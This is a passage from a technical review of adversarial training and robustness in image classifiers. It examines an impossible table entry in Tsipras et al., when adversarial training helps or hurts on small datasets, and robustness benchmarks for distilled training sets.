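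Averaging over batches could again be the innocent explanation for the mismatch. With batches of 100, there would be 19 full batches and a last one of 20 pictures. The accuracy on each full batch is a whole percentage and the accuracy on the last is a multiple of 5%, so the average over 20 batches is always a multiple of 0.05%, just like a count out of 2,000. Alternatively, the code could have filled the last batch by going back to the beginning and counting 80 pictures twice.

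Either habit gives a few pictures extra weight. If the code shuffled the pictures between the clean run and the attacked run, those would be different pictures each time, and the inequality could fail by a little, but not by 4.6 points. In the most extreme case, the attack does no harm, the pictures with extra weight in the clean run are all classified wrongly, and those with extra weight in the attacked run are all classified correctly. The gap is then 4.0 points under either explanation. A realistic gap would be well under one point.

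Separate random samples are not a serious explanation for the gap, even if the researchers drew 2,000 pictures for each figure and allowed repeats. When the true accuracy is near 72%, the difference between two such figures has a standard error of about 1.4 points. A gap of 4.6 points is then 3.3 standard errors, which chance would produce about once in 1,700 tries if the attack did not lower accuracy at all. If the attack lowered accuracy by 18 points, as it did on the training set, chance would have to account for more than 22 points, or over 15 standard errors.

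### Two figures that changed places

The paper's first public version, from May 2018, is more informative than any of these calculations. Its version of the table has the two clean test figures the other way round, with 70.05% for the ordinary classifier and 92.10% for the adversarially trained one. The other eight numbers are identical, and there is no reversed ordering. The impossible entry appeared when a later revision swapped the two figures.

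The older arrangement makes much more sense for the adversarially trained classifier. The classifier's clean accuracy would be 94.05% on the training set and 92.10% on the test set, an ordinary difference. The attack would lower its accuracy by 17.45 points on the test set, close to the 18.00 on the training set.

But the older arrangement gives the ordinary classifier 98.38% accuracy on the training set and 70.05% on the test set, a gap that is hard to believe for a model with 785 parameters and more than eleven thousand training images. Goodfellow and colleagues' linear classifier for threes and sevens, a very similar task, made only 1.6% errors on clean images. The older arrangement also shows adversarial training improving clean test accuracy by 22 points. That is hard to reconcile with the text of the first version, where Tsipras and colleagues remark that adversarial training might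 act as a regulariser but that in practice its costs seem to outweigh this benefit.

So 70.05% looks wrong in both places. Somebody may have noticed that the table and text disagreed and swapped the two figures, which made them fit the argument but violate the inequality. The 70.05% could originally have come from a different model, since the same experiment included a series of classifiers that used only some of the pixels, or it could be a typing error. The table may contain a second error, because 13.69 appears both as the ordinary classifier's accuracy on attacked training pictures and as the other classifier's sum of absolute weights. These two quantities are unrelated, though the match could be a coincidence.

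Public material does not establish what caused the entry, though a misprint is by far the most likely explanation. Tsipras and colleagues do not seem to have issued a correction. Their released code includes a training script and three trained networks for a reduced version of ImageNet, but not the linear classifier. Retraining the classifier from the paper's description would take a few minutes on an ordinary computer and would probably show which numbers belong in the table, though not how the wrong one got there.

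### What depends on the entry

Taken at face value, the printed table implies that adversarial training lowered this classifier's clean test accuracy by 22 points, from 92.10% to 70.05%. But if the 74.65% figure is right, the inequality means that the adversarially trained classifier's clean accuracy was at least that high. The drop was then at most 17.45 points, provided the 92.10% for the ordinary classifier is also correct. On the training set, the drop was 4.33 points.

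The paper's two theorems use no MNIST data. They concern an invented problem in which one feature agrees with the label with probability p, and a large number of others are each only faintly related to it. Each of these weak features follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small. Together they predict the label almost perfectly. But an attacker with a budget of 2η can subtract 2ηy from each, which makes them look exactly like the weak features of the other class. It follows that a classifier with a clean error rate of at most e has

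robust accuracy ≤ e · p/(1 − p)

With p = 0.7, a classifier that is right on 99% of clean inputs can be right on at most 2.3% under a worst-case attack. The proof uses only probability, so a wrong number in a table of measurements does not affect it.

The other theorem shows that adversarial training escapes this fate in the invented problem, by learning to rely on the one dependable feature. Its proof uses the closed-form attack for linear models. For the loss in that theorem, training against the worst case means minimising the average of

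max(0, 1 − y(w·x) + ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|))

plus a penalty on large weights. The last term inside the brackets is the same fall in margin that rules out the table entry, so the paper contains the means of catching its own mistake.

The evidence from deep networks is also separate, as are the paper's curves of clean accuracy against training-set size. Another table in the paper covers MNIST and CIFAR-10 at twelve combinations of attack type and budget, each with three kinds of training. In all 36 cases, accuracy is lower under attack than without it. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 92.20% to 79.57% and raised accuracy under attack from 0.00% to 41.93%, the trade-off that the linear example was meant to illustrate.

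## Does adversarial training help when examples are few?

The best evidence for a real small-data effect comes from the same paper as the misprint, but the misprint does not affect it. Tsipras and colleagues trained networks on increasingly large subsets of three datasets and found that adversarial training can raise clean accuracy when training images are few. The effect depends on the dataset and the attack. Later experiments found that when images are few, adversarial training against attacks that hide part of what identifies an object lowers even robust accuracy, which it is meant to raise.

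### Clean accuracy on small and large training sets

Tsipras and colleagues compared normal and adversarial training on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet that keeps only certain animals and merges similar classes, so that all breeds of dog become "dog". For each training-set size, they trained one network normally and others against PGD, then measured every network's accuracy on clean test images. With few training images, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST. The benefit shrank as the training sets grew, and eventually the normally trained networks became more accurate than the others. The results were published as curves without a table, so the exact training-set sizes at which this happened are hard to determine.

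They did tabulate results for the full MNIST and CIFAR-10 training sets. On MNIST, adversarial training with a small ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 gave 99.36% clean accuracy, compared with 99.31% for ordinary training. The difference is five images in 10,000, which chance easily explains. At a budget of 0.3, clean accuracy fell to 97.37%. On CIFAR-10, even a budget of 2/255 lowered clean accuracy from 92.20% to 89.64%. Some of the loss comes from never training on clean images. At 8/255, making half of each batch clean raised clean accuracy from 79.57% to 84.72%, but it also cut accuracy under attack from 41.93% to 37.56%.

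Kurakin and colleagues had already suggested why the size of the dataset might matter. Earlier papers had reported that adversarial training improved clean accuracy, but on ImageNet it lowered it slightly, from 78.4% to 77.6%. Their explanation is that adversarial training acts as a regulariser, meaning something that stops a model from fitting its training data too closely. Test error splits into two parts:

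test error = training error + (test error − training error)

A regulariser usually raises the training error and narrows the gap between training and test error. With few labelled images, the gap is the main problem, so narrowing it helps. On ImageNet, even the best models of the time still made many errors on their own training images, and a regulariser added more errors than it prevented by narrowing the gap. A deeper network lost slightly less clean accuracy, falling from 78.7% to 78.1%. Kurakin and colleagues did not vary the number of training images, so their explanation was a conjecture when they proposed it.

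### How worst-case training screens out chance patterns

An input that has nothing to do with the label will seem slightly related to it in any finite sample, just as a fair coin tossed 100 times rarely lands heads exactly 50 times. The apparent relationship is typically proportional to 1/√n for n examples. Tsipras and colleagues call this "hallucinated" information, and an ordinary classifier relies on it.

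A linear classifier shows how adversarial training interferes. Let cᵢ be the average of y·xᵢ over the training set, which measures how strongly input i seems to go with the label y. Suppose training minimises the average of −y(w·x) plus half the sum of the squared weights, a simpler loss than cross-entropy. Ordinary training then sets each weight wᵢ equal to cᵢ. A worst-case ℓ∞ attack adds ε|wᵢ| to the loss for every input, and the best weights become

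wᵢ = sign(cᵢ) · max(|cᵢ| − ε, 0)

Any input whose average lies between −ε and ε gets no weight at all.

An invented problem has 1,001 inputs, each with a standard deviation of 1. One input is strong, with mean y, and the other 1,000 are weak, with mean 0.03y. With 100 training examples, chance shifts each weak input's average by about 0.1, more than three times its true value. With 10,000 examples, the shift is only 0.01. The table gives the accuracies for ε = 0.3, assuming typical training averages.

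| Training | 100 examples, clean | 100 examples, attacked | 10,000 examples, clean | 10,000 examples, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.9% | 0.0% | 91.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 84.1% | 74.2% | 84.1% | 75.8% |

With 100 examples, the ordinary classifier's weights on the thousand weak inputs are mostly due to chance, and together these inputs outweigh the strong one. Adversarial training removes nearly all of them, which raises clean accuracy by 13 points. With 10,000 examples, the weights on the weak inputs mostly reflect real signal and improve the ordinary classifier's accuracy. The adversarially trained classifier still doesn't use these inputs, and its clean accuracy is 7 points lower. The networks trained on MNIST showed a similar crossover.

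No such simple rule describes a deep network, but Tsipras and colleagues saw the same pattern in their linear classifiers for fives and sevens. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels barely correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave weight only to pixels whose correlation exceeded a threshold that depended on the budget. On this task, a classifier trained normally on only a few of the most strongly correlated pixels resisted attack better than the adversarially trained one.

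### When attacked accuracy may exceed clean accuracy

In the table above, the adversarially trained classifier scores 74.2% under attack with 100 training examples, and the ordinary one scores 70.9% without an attack. The attack is the strongest possible, so 74.2% is a true robust accuracy. This is consistent with the inequality, which only compares a classifier's robust accuracy with its own clean accuracy. The adversarially trained classifier's clean accuracy is 84.1%.

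In general, model B's robust accuracy exceeds model A's clean accuracy exactly when

clean accuracy of B − clean accuracy of A > clean accuracy of B − robust accuracy of B

B's accuracy under attack can exceed the other network's clean accuracy only if B's advantage on clean inputs is larger than its loss under attack. In the example, the advantage is 13.2 points and the loss is 9.9. Likewise, a paper can consistently report 65% robust accuracy for an adversarially trained network and 60% clean accuracy for an ordinary one, provided the adversarially trained network scores at least 65% on clean pictures. The entry in the table for fives and sevens was impossible because both of its figures described the same classifier.

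None of the full-data networks that Tsipras and colleagues tabulate comes close to meeting this condition for a cross-model reversal. The closest is an MNIST network trained against a small Euclidean budget, which has 97.70% accuracy under attack, compared with 99.31% clean accuracy for ordinary training. Their curves for smaller training sets show only clean accuracy, so we can't tell from these curves whether any of those networks met the condition.

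Such a result would be a reason to choose the adversarially trained model, since it would be more accurate with and without an attack. It would be weaker evidence that adversarial training itself is needed. If the benefit comes from regularisation, a better-regularised ordinary model might also have passed 65% on clean pictures. In the invented problem, applying the threshold of 0.3 directly gives the same 84.1% without adversarial training. The 60% baseline should therefore be tuned as carefully as the defended model, and so should the baselines in comparisons that involve distilled training sets, which replace a large dataset with a few artificial pictures.

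### How the budget and the sample size interact

Xing, Song and Cheng (2022), in *Phase Transition from Clean Training to Adversarial Training*, prove that in linear regression with d inputs and n examples, adversarial training behaves differently from ordinary training only when its Euclidean perturbation budget exceeds a critical value of order √(d/n). Random sampling typically causes an error of the same order in the fitted weights, so below the critical budget, the attack's effect on the weights is too small to distinguish from sampling error.

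For deep networks, Xing and colleagues used a substitute measure of the critical budget. They trained a network normally and noted its loss on clean test pictures, then trained adversarially with larger and larger budgets until the loss on attacked training pictures reached the same level. On CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer network, the critical budget was 0.5/255 with 50,000 training pictures and 3.3/255 with 10,000, a 6.6-fold increase. On CIFAR-100 it was 1.0/255 with 50,000 pictures and 4.0/255 with 25,000, a fourfold increase. The linear formula predicts much smaller increases, by factors of about 2.2 (√5) and 1.4 (√2). Xing and colleagues point out that the formula leaves out the extra capacity networks need to fit the attacked versions of more pictures.

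At a budget of 2/255, adversarial training on 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures should stay fairly close to ordinary training, while on 50,000 it differs clearly. This helps to explain why the loss in clean accuracy shrinks on small sets, but not why accuracy should rise. It also fits the difference between datasets. On MNIST, one network's critical budget was 48/255, more than half the usual attack budget of 0.3. On the full CIFAR-10 set, it was a sixteenth of the usual 8/255.

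In the same experiments, Xing and colleagues tried FGSM training with six budgets between 1/255 and 16/255. Catastrophic overfitting began at 8/255 with 50,000 CIFAR-10 images but not until 12/255 with 10,000. At least in this setting, a smaller training set made catastrophic overfitting less likely, which counts against the idea that scarce data encourages networks to exploit FGSM.

### Attacks that remove class information

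Adversarial training can lead to lower robust accuracy than ordinary training on the same few examples, even when the training attack matches the test attack. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2023) found this in *Why Adversarial Training Can Hurt Robust Accuracy* for what they call directed attacks, which use their budget to reduce the information about the class. Examples are a sticker over part of a road sign, or poor light on the animal in a photograph. The change is visible, but a person would still give the right answer.

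Their proof concerns an invented problem with two classes and d inputs. The first input is r/2 for one class and −r/2 for the other, so it identifies the class. The remaining d − 1 inputs are pure noise with standard deviation σ. The attacker may change only the first input, and by less than r/2, so a classifier that used only that input would never be wrong. There are fewer than d − 1 training examples.

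1. With so many noise inputs, some combination of them always separates the training examples perfectly by luck. Let γ be the widest margin that any such combination achieves. It is roughly σ√((d − 1)/n), so it is large when examples are few.
2. The classifier is the one that separates the training examples with the widest possible margin, which is where logistic regression ends up if training continues long enough.
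3. A training attack with budget ε_tr pushes each example towards the true boundary. The distance between the classes along the first input shrinks from r to r − 2ε_tr, while the noise inputs stay as they were.
4. The widest-margin classifier therefore divides its weight between the first input and the noise combination in the ratio (r − 2ε_tr) : 2γ. The larger the training budget, the less it uses the only input that matters.

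Against a test attack with budget ε, the result is

robust accuracy = Φ( (r − 2ε)(r − 2ε_tr) / (4σγ) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Robust accuracy falls steadily as ε_tr rises. The theorem also covers attacks that may change any input as long as the changes add up to a small total, provided the signal is strong enough. The best such attack spends its whole budget on the input with the largest weight, which is then the useful one.

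One of the paper's simulations used d = 1,000, n = 50, r = 6, σ = 1 and a test budget of 2.5. Putting the typical value γ ≈ 4.47 into the formulas gives:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Answers an attack can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 63% | 37% |
| Adversarial, budget 2.5 | 63% | 52% | 21% |

Adversarial training makes the answers more stable, as intended, but the classifier is now wrong so often without an attack that its robust accuracy falls by 11 points. The last column, which Clarysse and colleagues call susceptibility, counts changes both from right to wrong and from wrong to right. For the adversarially trained classifier, about half of the answers that an attack can change start out wrong, so a change could correct them.

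Adversarial training does the most harm at intermediate sample sizes. As n falls, γ grows and the gap between adversarial and ordinary training widens at first. With very few examples, ordinary training also fails to find the useful input, so both classifiers are poor and the gap closes.

### Birds in bad light and pictures with a patch missing

The researchers then looked for the same behaviour in photographs. Their Waterbirds dataset contains photos of birds pasted onto unrelated backgrounds, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. They started from networks pretrained on ImageNet, so ordinary networks had less than 10% error on clean test pictures even with the smallest training sets.

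One attack brightened or darkened the bird by up to 0.3, with pixel values between 0 and 1, and left the background alone. Another blurred the bird as if it had moved during the exposure. At test time, the researchers tried 65 levels of brightness or all 15 levels of blur and counted a picture as correct only if the network was right at every level. The levels include no change, so adversarial accuracy could not exceed clean accuracy under these attacks. Testing so many levels also leaves little chance that a failed search would overstate a model's adversarial accuracy, which is a real concern with PGD.

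With 20 training pictures, adversarial training raised the robust error for both attacks. The paper gives figures for one comparison, in which the researchers stopped training each network at the point where it performed best on separate pictures. The robust error under the brightness attack then averaged 33.5% after adversarial training (66.5% robust accuracy) and 29.1% after ordinary training (70.9%). Stopping early narrowed the gap but didn't close it, so training for too long was not the whole cause.

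With more training pictures, adversarial training went from harmful to helpful. In an earlier version of the paper, Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022) put this change at about 200 pictures for the brightness attack. For motion blur, adversarial training already helped with 50. The same change from harm to benefit occurred with two other network designs under the brightness attack.

On CIFAR-10, the attack placed a black square of two by two pixels anywhere in the picture. The researchers trained an 18-layer network three times for each training-set size, and again adversarial training raised the robust error on small sets and lowered it on large ones. Trying all roughly 900 positions was too slow during training, so the training attack used the loss gradient to pick a few candidates and kept the most damaging one. With 500 training pictures, letting the training attack try more positions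 made the network less susceptible but also less accurate, and the robust error rose. The proof predicts this rise, although a more thorough training attack usually gives a more robust network.

### Why the results differ

The invented problem with one strong and 1,000 weak inputs can reproduce both findings. Under an ℓ∞ attack, most of the penalty on the weights falls on those that are due to chance. Suppose instead that the attacker may change only the strong input. The penalty then falls on that input's weight alone, and the chance weights stay as large as before. With a budget of 0.6 on the strong input, the accuracies are:

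| Training | 100 examples, clean | 100 examples, attacked | 10,000 examples, clean | 10,000 examples, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.9% | 64.7% | 91.0% | 82.1% |
| Adversarial | 65.2% | 62.5% | 88.6% | 83.7% |

With 100 examples, adversarial training lowers robust accuracy because the classifier puts less weight on its one good input and more on chance patterns. Robust accuracy rises with 10,000 examples, when the weak inputs are reliable enough for the classifier to shift some weight to them. At small sample sizes, the effect of adversarial training therefore depends on whether the training attack penalises the chance patterns or the useful signal.

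Clarysse and colleagues tested this distinction on photographs by also training and testing Waterbirds networks with the usual ℓ2 (Euclidean) and ℓ∞ budgets. Adversarial training improved robust accuracy under these budgets even with very few photographs, so the harm to robust accuracy was specific to directed attacks. Under an ℓ∞ budget of just 2/255, the ordinary networks got every attacked photograph wrong, while the adversarially trained ones got some right.

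| Training data | Attack | Clean accuracy with few pictures | Robust accuracy with few pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | Higher | Not reported |
| CIFAR-10, Restricted ImageNet | ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | Little benefit | Not reported |
| Waterbirds | ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | Lower | Higher |
| Waterbirds | Brightness, blur | Lower | Lower |
| CIFAR-10 | Black square | Lower | Lower |

The entries compare adversarial training with ordinary training. The kind of attack explains the column for robust accuracy, but not why ℓ2 and ℓ∞ training raised clean accuracy on MNIST and lowered it on Waterbirds. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that a good MNIST classifier already needs to ignore small pixel changes, and that ignoring them matters less for photographs. Pretraining is another likely reason. The MNIST networks were trained from scratch on a few digits, so they had much to gain from a regulariser. The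 Waterbirds networks already had useful features from ImageNet, and training against an attack may have removed some of them.

Clarysse and colleagues suspect that when examples are few, it is better not to train on attacks that remove much class information, even if the model will face such attacks later. They had not tested this, and it goes against the usual advice to train on the attack one expects.

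### How many examples robustness needs

Even where adversarial training helps, high robust accuracy may require more examples than high clean accuracy. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this for a simple model of the data in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. In that setting, the difference can be large and holds for every training algorithm and type of classifier, because the examples themselves do not contain enough information. They also found a similar gap in experiments on standard image datasets.

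Two theoretical papers from 2026 seem to contradict this. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, and Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, show that robustness need not increase the number of examples at all. Let D be the VC dimension of a family of classifiers, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. If some member of the family is right under every allowed change, then a robust error of at most e, with probability at least 1 − δ, requires about

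n = constant × (D + log(1/δ)) / e

examples. Ordinary learning has a bound of the same form. The results are compatible because they answer different questions. The 2026 bounds hold for the hardest possible distribution of data, and some distributions are already that hard without an attacker. Schmidt and colleagues fixed one particular distribution on which clean learning is easy, and there robustness costs extra.

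The method that achieves these bounds trains many models adversarially on random parts of the training set and combines their predictions by vote. Plain adversarial training can fail in this setting even when D is 1. An attacker can often fool any single model, but to defeat the vote, the same altered input has to fool at least half of the models. Montasser also proves that for some families, the number of models needed grows exponentially with D, and with fewer models the method can fail however many examples there are.

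These theorems guarantee little for small training sets. In the main step of their proof, Hanneke and Shaeiri leave out each of the n examples in turn and show that the vote fails on at most 60D of them. For a linear classifier of MNIST digits, D is 785, so this limit is informative only when there are more than 47,100 examples. The constant 60 is probably far from the best possible, but the guarantee does not cover training sets of a few hundred images.

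*More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (2020) proves that a larger training set can widen the difference in clean test error between adversarially trained and ordinary models. This also happens in the invented problem, because only the ordinary classifier learns to use the weak inputs as examples accumulate. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) describes cases in which more data even makes an adversarially trained model worse on clean inputs.

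Results also depend on which examples a training set contains. In the simplified model of *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026), adding hard training examples steadily raises an adversarially trained classifier's clean accuracy on hard test examples, but steadily lowers its robust accuracy on them if the attack budget is larger than their useful signal. Two small training sets of equal size could therefore give quite different results.

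Most recent experiments with few labels still use many images. *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction* (2025) used as few as 500 labelled images, 1% of CIFAR-10's labels, but added about 50,000 unlabelled images, which an intermediate model chose from a pool of 500,000. With 1% or 10% of the labels, robust accuracy was higher when this model was CLIP, a large network already trained on images and their captions, than when the researchers trained their own. With 20% or more, their own model did about as well or better. The experiment compares ways of choosing extra images for adversarial training, so it does not test whether adversarial training would beat ordinary training on the 500 labelled images alone.

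## Distilled training sets that appear to give more robust models

Dataset distillation replaces a large training set with a few synthetic images per class. For CIFAR-10, one image per class means that ten images replace 50,000. In *DD-RobustBench*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2024) reported that models trained on distilled sets are generally more robust than models trained on the full data, and that smaller distilled sets often do better than larger ones. If so, training on a small distilled set could make a model more robust without adversarial training.

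These results on distilled training sets do not show adversarial accuracy above clean accuracy. The claim is that models trained on distilled sets are more robust than other models, which can be true without any model's adversarial accuracy exceeding its own clean accuracy. Much of the claim also depends on how robustness is measured.

Write S for the synthetic set and θ(S) for the parameters of a model trained on it. Distillation looks for the S that minimises

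average over real training pictures of L(θ(S), x, y)

The program adjusts the pixels of the synthetic pictures. Solving the problem directly takes a lot of computation, because every change to S means training another model, so most methods use a substitute goal. Dataset condensation (DC) adjusts the synthetic pictures so that they produce training gradients similar to those from the real ones. Distribution matching (DM) and its improved version, IDM, match the features that networks compute from the pictures. Matching training trajectories (MTT) is designed to reproduce the path that a network's weights take during ordinary training. A more recent method, D4M, produces its pictures with a generative model.

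### Clean and attacked accuracy side by side

Wu and colleagues tested nine methods with 1, 5, 10, 30 and 50 pictures per class. They trained new networks on each distilled set, mostly small ones with three convolutional blocks, and attacked the real test pictures. Their PGD results are not fully reliable. At a budget of 8/255, the network trained on all of CIFAR-10 scored 0.57% under PGD but only 0.12% under FGSM, which should be the weaker attack. AutoAttack is a better guide, and it gave these CIFAR-10 results:

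| Training set | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC, 1 per class | 29.73% | 23.48% | 18.19% | 10.25% |
| DC, 10 per class | 46.07% | 28.67% | 16.00% | 3.67% |
| DC, 50 per class | 55.08% | 30.03% | 13.38% | 1.49% |
| MTT, 1 per class | 45.74% | 29.25% | 16.41% | 3.88% |
| MTT, 10 per class | 60.98% | 35.79% | 17.95% | 2.47% |
| MTT, 50 per class | 70.45% | 40.12% | 17.41% | 1.31% |
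| D4M, 1 per class | 23.39% | 14.75% | 7.88% | 1.93% |
| D4M, 10 per class | 48.16% | 32.19% | 18.51% | 5.07% |
| D4M, 50 per class | 69.81% | 43.00% | 21.77% | 3.50% |
| Full data | 84.45% | 41.76% | 12.44% | 0.49% |

Neither FGSM nor PGD gave an adversarial accuracy above clean accuracy, though both could have, unlike AutoAttack. One printed figure breaks the related rule that a larger perturbation budget cannot raise accuracy. For a CIFAR-100 network trained on 50 images per class, accuracy under FGSM is 1.61% at 4/255 and 24.00% at 8/255. The neighbouring entries are all below 2%, so the 24.00% is almost certainly a misprint.

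The training set that appears most robust depends on the attack budget. The full-data network beat 42 of the 45 distilled CIFAR-10 sets at 1/255, but only two at 2/255. The best distilled set at 2/255, made by IDM with five images per class, kept 25.85% accuracy, about twice the full-data figure. This is a real advantage in accuracy under attack, but it appears only when the budget is large enough for the attack to make most of the full-data network's correct answers wrong.

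The results on the other datasets conflict. On CIFAR-100, 43 of the 45 distilled sets beat the full data at 1/255, and all 45 did at 2/255. On TinyImageNet, a reduced ImageNet with 200 classes, only two did at 1/255 and five at 2/255.

The CIFAR-100 result may be partly due to a poor baseline. The network trained on the full dataset had 55.74% clean accuracy and 7.26% adversarial accuracy at 1/255, so it kept about an eighth of its correct answers. On TinyImageNet, a harder task, a slightly deeper network kept a quarter of its correct answers.

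Wu and colleagues tested one distillation method on the complete ImageNet, and training on the full data gave higher accuracy under both FGSM and PGD. Training on 50 synthetic images per class gave 46.13% clean accuracy and 0.60% accuracy under FGSM at 2/255, compared with 69.76% and 7.11% for the full data.

### What a constant classifier would score

The claim that smaller sets give more robust models rests mainly on a ratio that Wu and colleagues call the drop rate:

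drop rate = (clean accuracy − adversarial accuracy) / clean accuracy

The drop rate was chosen because it partly evens out differences in clean accuracy. The simple gap between clean and adversarial accuracy favours inaccurate models, since a model with 30% clean accuracy can't lose more than 30 points. Under the drop rate, any model that loses all its correct answers scores 100%, whatever its clean accuracy.

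But a classifier that labels every picture "ship" gets the best possible score on both measures, a gap of zero and a drop rate of 0%, without having learned anything about pictures. On ten equally common classes, its clean accuracy is 10%, and its robust accuracy is also 10% at any attack budget because no attack can change its output.

Here are all three measures for MTT under AutoAttack at 2/255:

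| CIFAR-10 training set | Clean | Attacked | Gap in points | Drop rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per class | 45.74% | 16.41% | 29.33 | 64% |
| 5 per class | 57.19% | 17.39% | 39.80 | 70% |
| 10 per class | 60.98% | 17.95% | 43.03 | 71% |
| 30 per class | 66.23% | 17.14% | 49.09 | 74% |
| 50 per class | 70.45% | 17.41% | 53.04 | 75% |
| Full data | 84.45% | 12.44% | 72.01 | 85% |
| None (constant answer) | 10.00% | 10.00% | 0.00 | 0% |

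Accuracy under attack hardly changes between 1 and 50 distilled images per class. The drop rate still rises steadily with set size, because models trained on larger sets classify more clean images correctly, and the attack then makes them misclassify those additional images. Switching from the largest set to the smallest lowers clean accuracy by 25 points without improving accuracy under attack.

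A model can improve its gap and drop rate by misclassifying its fragile pictures even before they are attacked. If the full-data network misclassified every picture on which AutoAttack succeeds, its clean accuracy would fall from 84.45% to 12.44% and its drop rate from 85% to zero, but its accuracy under attack would stay the same.

On TinyImageNet, the distilled set is more robust than the full data by drop rate, but its network classified only about half as many attacked images correctly. Training on one DM image per class gave 4.06% clean accuracy and 0.88% accuracy under AutoAttack at 2/255, a drop rate of 78%. Training on the full data gave 38.77% and 1.74%, a drop rate of 96%.

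The drop rate measures how likely an attack is to make a correct prediction wrong, which is useful to know. For choosing a model that will face attacks, accuracy under attack matters more, and it should at least beat that of a model that always predicts the same class. At 4/255, only two of the 45 distilled CIFAR-10 sets produced models that did, with accuracies of 10.25% and 11.17%. At 8/255 none did, and the best accuracy under PGD was 4.44%.

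### Smoother boundaries or weaker models?

Wu and colleagues suggest that distillation introduces "refined knowledge", but they don't test this. It could mean that training on a few representative pictures gives the network smoother boundaries between classes, farther from typical test pictures. Another possible explanation is that a network trained on ten pictures is weak, its output changes little with its input, and it gets few answers right that an attack could make wrong.

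Small gradients alone don't protect a model, because scaling down a network's scores shrinks its margins along with its gradients. As with the linear classifier for fives and sevens, a picture is safe when its margin is large compared with the gradient, meaning the boundary is far away.

The AutoAttack results give a rough estimate of that distance. If the attack fails on a picture at one budget and succeeds at the next, the nearest known adversarial example lies between the two. For the full-data CIFAR-10 network, the attack succeeded on half of the correctly classified pictures by a budget of about 1/255. For the network trained on one DM picture per class, reaching half took a little over 3/255. So the boundaries do seem to lie farther from the pictures that the DM-trained network classifies correctly.

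Part of this is selection, because a weak network may be right only on easy pictures. Selection can't explain all of it, because the DM network still classified 11.17% of all test pictures correctly at 4/255, whereas the full-data network had already fallen to 12.44% at 2/255. But 11% is about the share of one class in the test set. If the network tends to predict one class, the pictures of that class will be both correct and hard to attack, much as with the constant classifier. Counting the pictures still classified correctly under attack by class would show whether this happened.

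A weak model with little to lose can't be the whole story either, because some distilled sets with similar clean accuracy differ greatly under attack. Wu and colleagues varied a method that stores several shrunken pictures in the space of one, keeping storage at ten pictures per class. These are the results at 2/255:

| Downsampling factor | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.81% | 21.27% |
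| 2 | 62.06% | 20.53% |
| 3 | 63.54% | 14.88% |
| 4 | 61.21% | 8.91% |

Raising the factor from 1 to 2 added ten points of clean accuracy with almost no loss of accuracy under attack. Factors 2 and 4 gave nearly the same clean accuracy, but accuracy under attack was less than half as high with factor 4. The random changes made to pictures during distillation and training also affected the results. Random mirroring alone gave 49.16% clean accuracy and 21.76% under AutoAttack, while random crops alone gave 48.48% and 16.73%.

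Robustness therefore depends on the content of the synthetic pictures, not only on their number. The benchmark compares distilled sets with the full data but not with equally small sets of real pictures, so it does not show whether the effect requires distillation. Ordinary training on 1, 10 and 50 random photographs per class, followed by AutoAttack at the same budgets, would settle this with little compute.

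### How BEARD's pooled scores favour distilled sets

*BEARD* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2024) also found that models trained on distilled sets were more robust. It tested six distillation methods, with 1, 10 and 50 images per class, against five attacks including PGD and AutoAttack, mostly at 8/255. Some attacks were untargeted, so any wrong answer counted as a success, while others were targeted at a particular wrong class.

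Instead of accuracies, they report an index made from two ratios. The robustness ratio is

100 × (1 − average attack success / maximum attack success)

where attack success is the share of all test pictures that go from right to wrong. The other ratio is the average time a successful attack takes, divided by the maximum time. The index weights the two equally, and higher is meant to be better. For targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 it gives:

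| Training set | 1 per class | 10 per class | 50 per class | All three pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC | 27.19 | 25.73 | 22.36 | 29.35 |
| DSA (DC with augmentation) | 26.11 | 23.31 | 21.75 | 36.43 |
| MTT | 25.67 | 22.21 | 19.82 | 32.26 |
| DM | 24.87 | 20.90 | 19.70 | 36.01 |
| IDM | 21.92 | 20.41 | 17.11 | 27.75 |
| BACON (a Bayesian method) | 24.62 | 20.83 | 19.10 | 33.05 |
| Full data | – | – | – | 24.91 |

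All six pooled scores are higher than the full data's, but only four of the 18 separate scores are. Every pooled score is also higher than all three scores it combines. An average cannot be higher than every score in it, so the maximum in the formula must change with the group of models being scored.

Scoring accurate and inaccurate models together can raise the robustness ratio even when none of them resists the attack. For example, if an attack breaks every correct answer of three models with clean accuracies of 30%, 50% and 70%, each model scored separately has an average attack success equal to its maximum, so its ratio is 0. Scored together, the average is 50, the maximum is 70 and the ratio is 29. The full data has only one training-set size, so its score is not raised in this way.

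The ratio is hard to interpret even for a single model. If every attack succeeds on 1% of the images, the average equals the maximum and the model scores 0, the same as a model for which every attack succeeds on every image. The constant classifier has no score because its ratio would be zero divided by zero.

The trend with set size is also less regular under untargeted attacks than under targeted ones. On CIFAR-10, the index fell steadily as the number of images increased for only two of the six methods, and for BACON it rose from 25.79 to 28.48.

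Zhou and colleagues then added adversarial training. Under untargeted attacks, the full-data index rose from 25.12 to 41.33, while the distilled sets reached between 33.13 and 39.05. Without adversarial training, all six distillation methods had scored above the full data. The index is a poor measure, but the full data scored highest here even though pooling favours the distilled sets. Having many real images seems to help once models are trained for robustness.

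### Distilling for robustness on purpose

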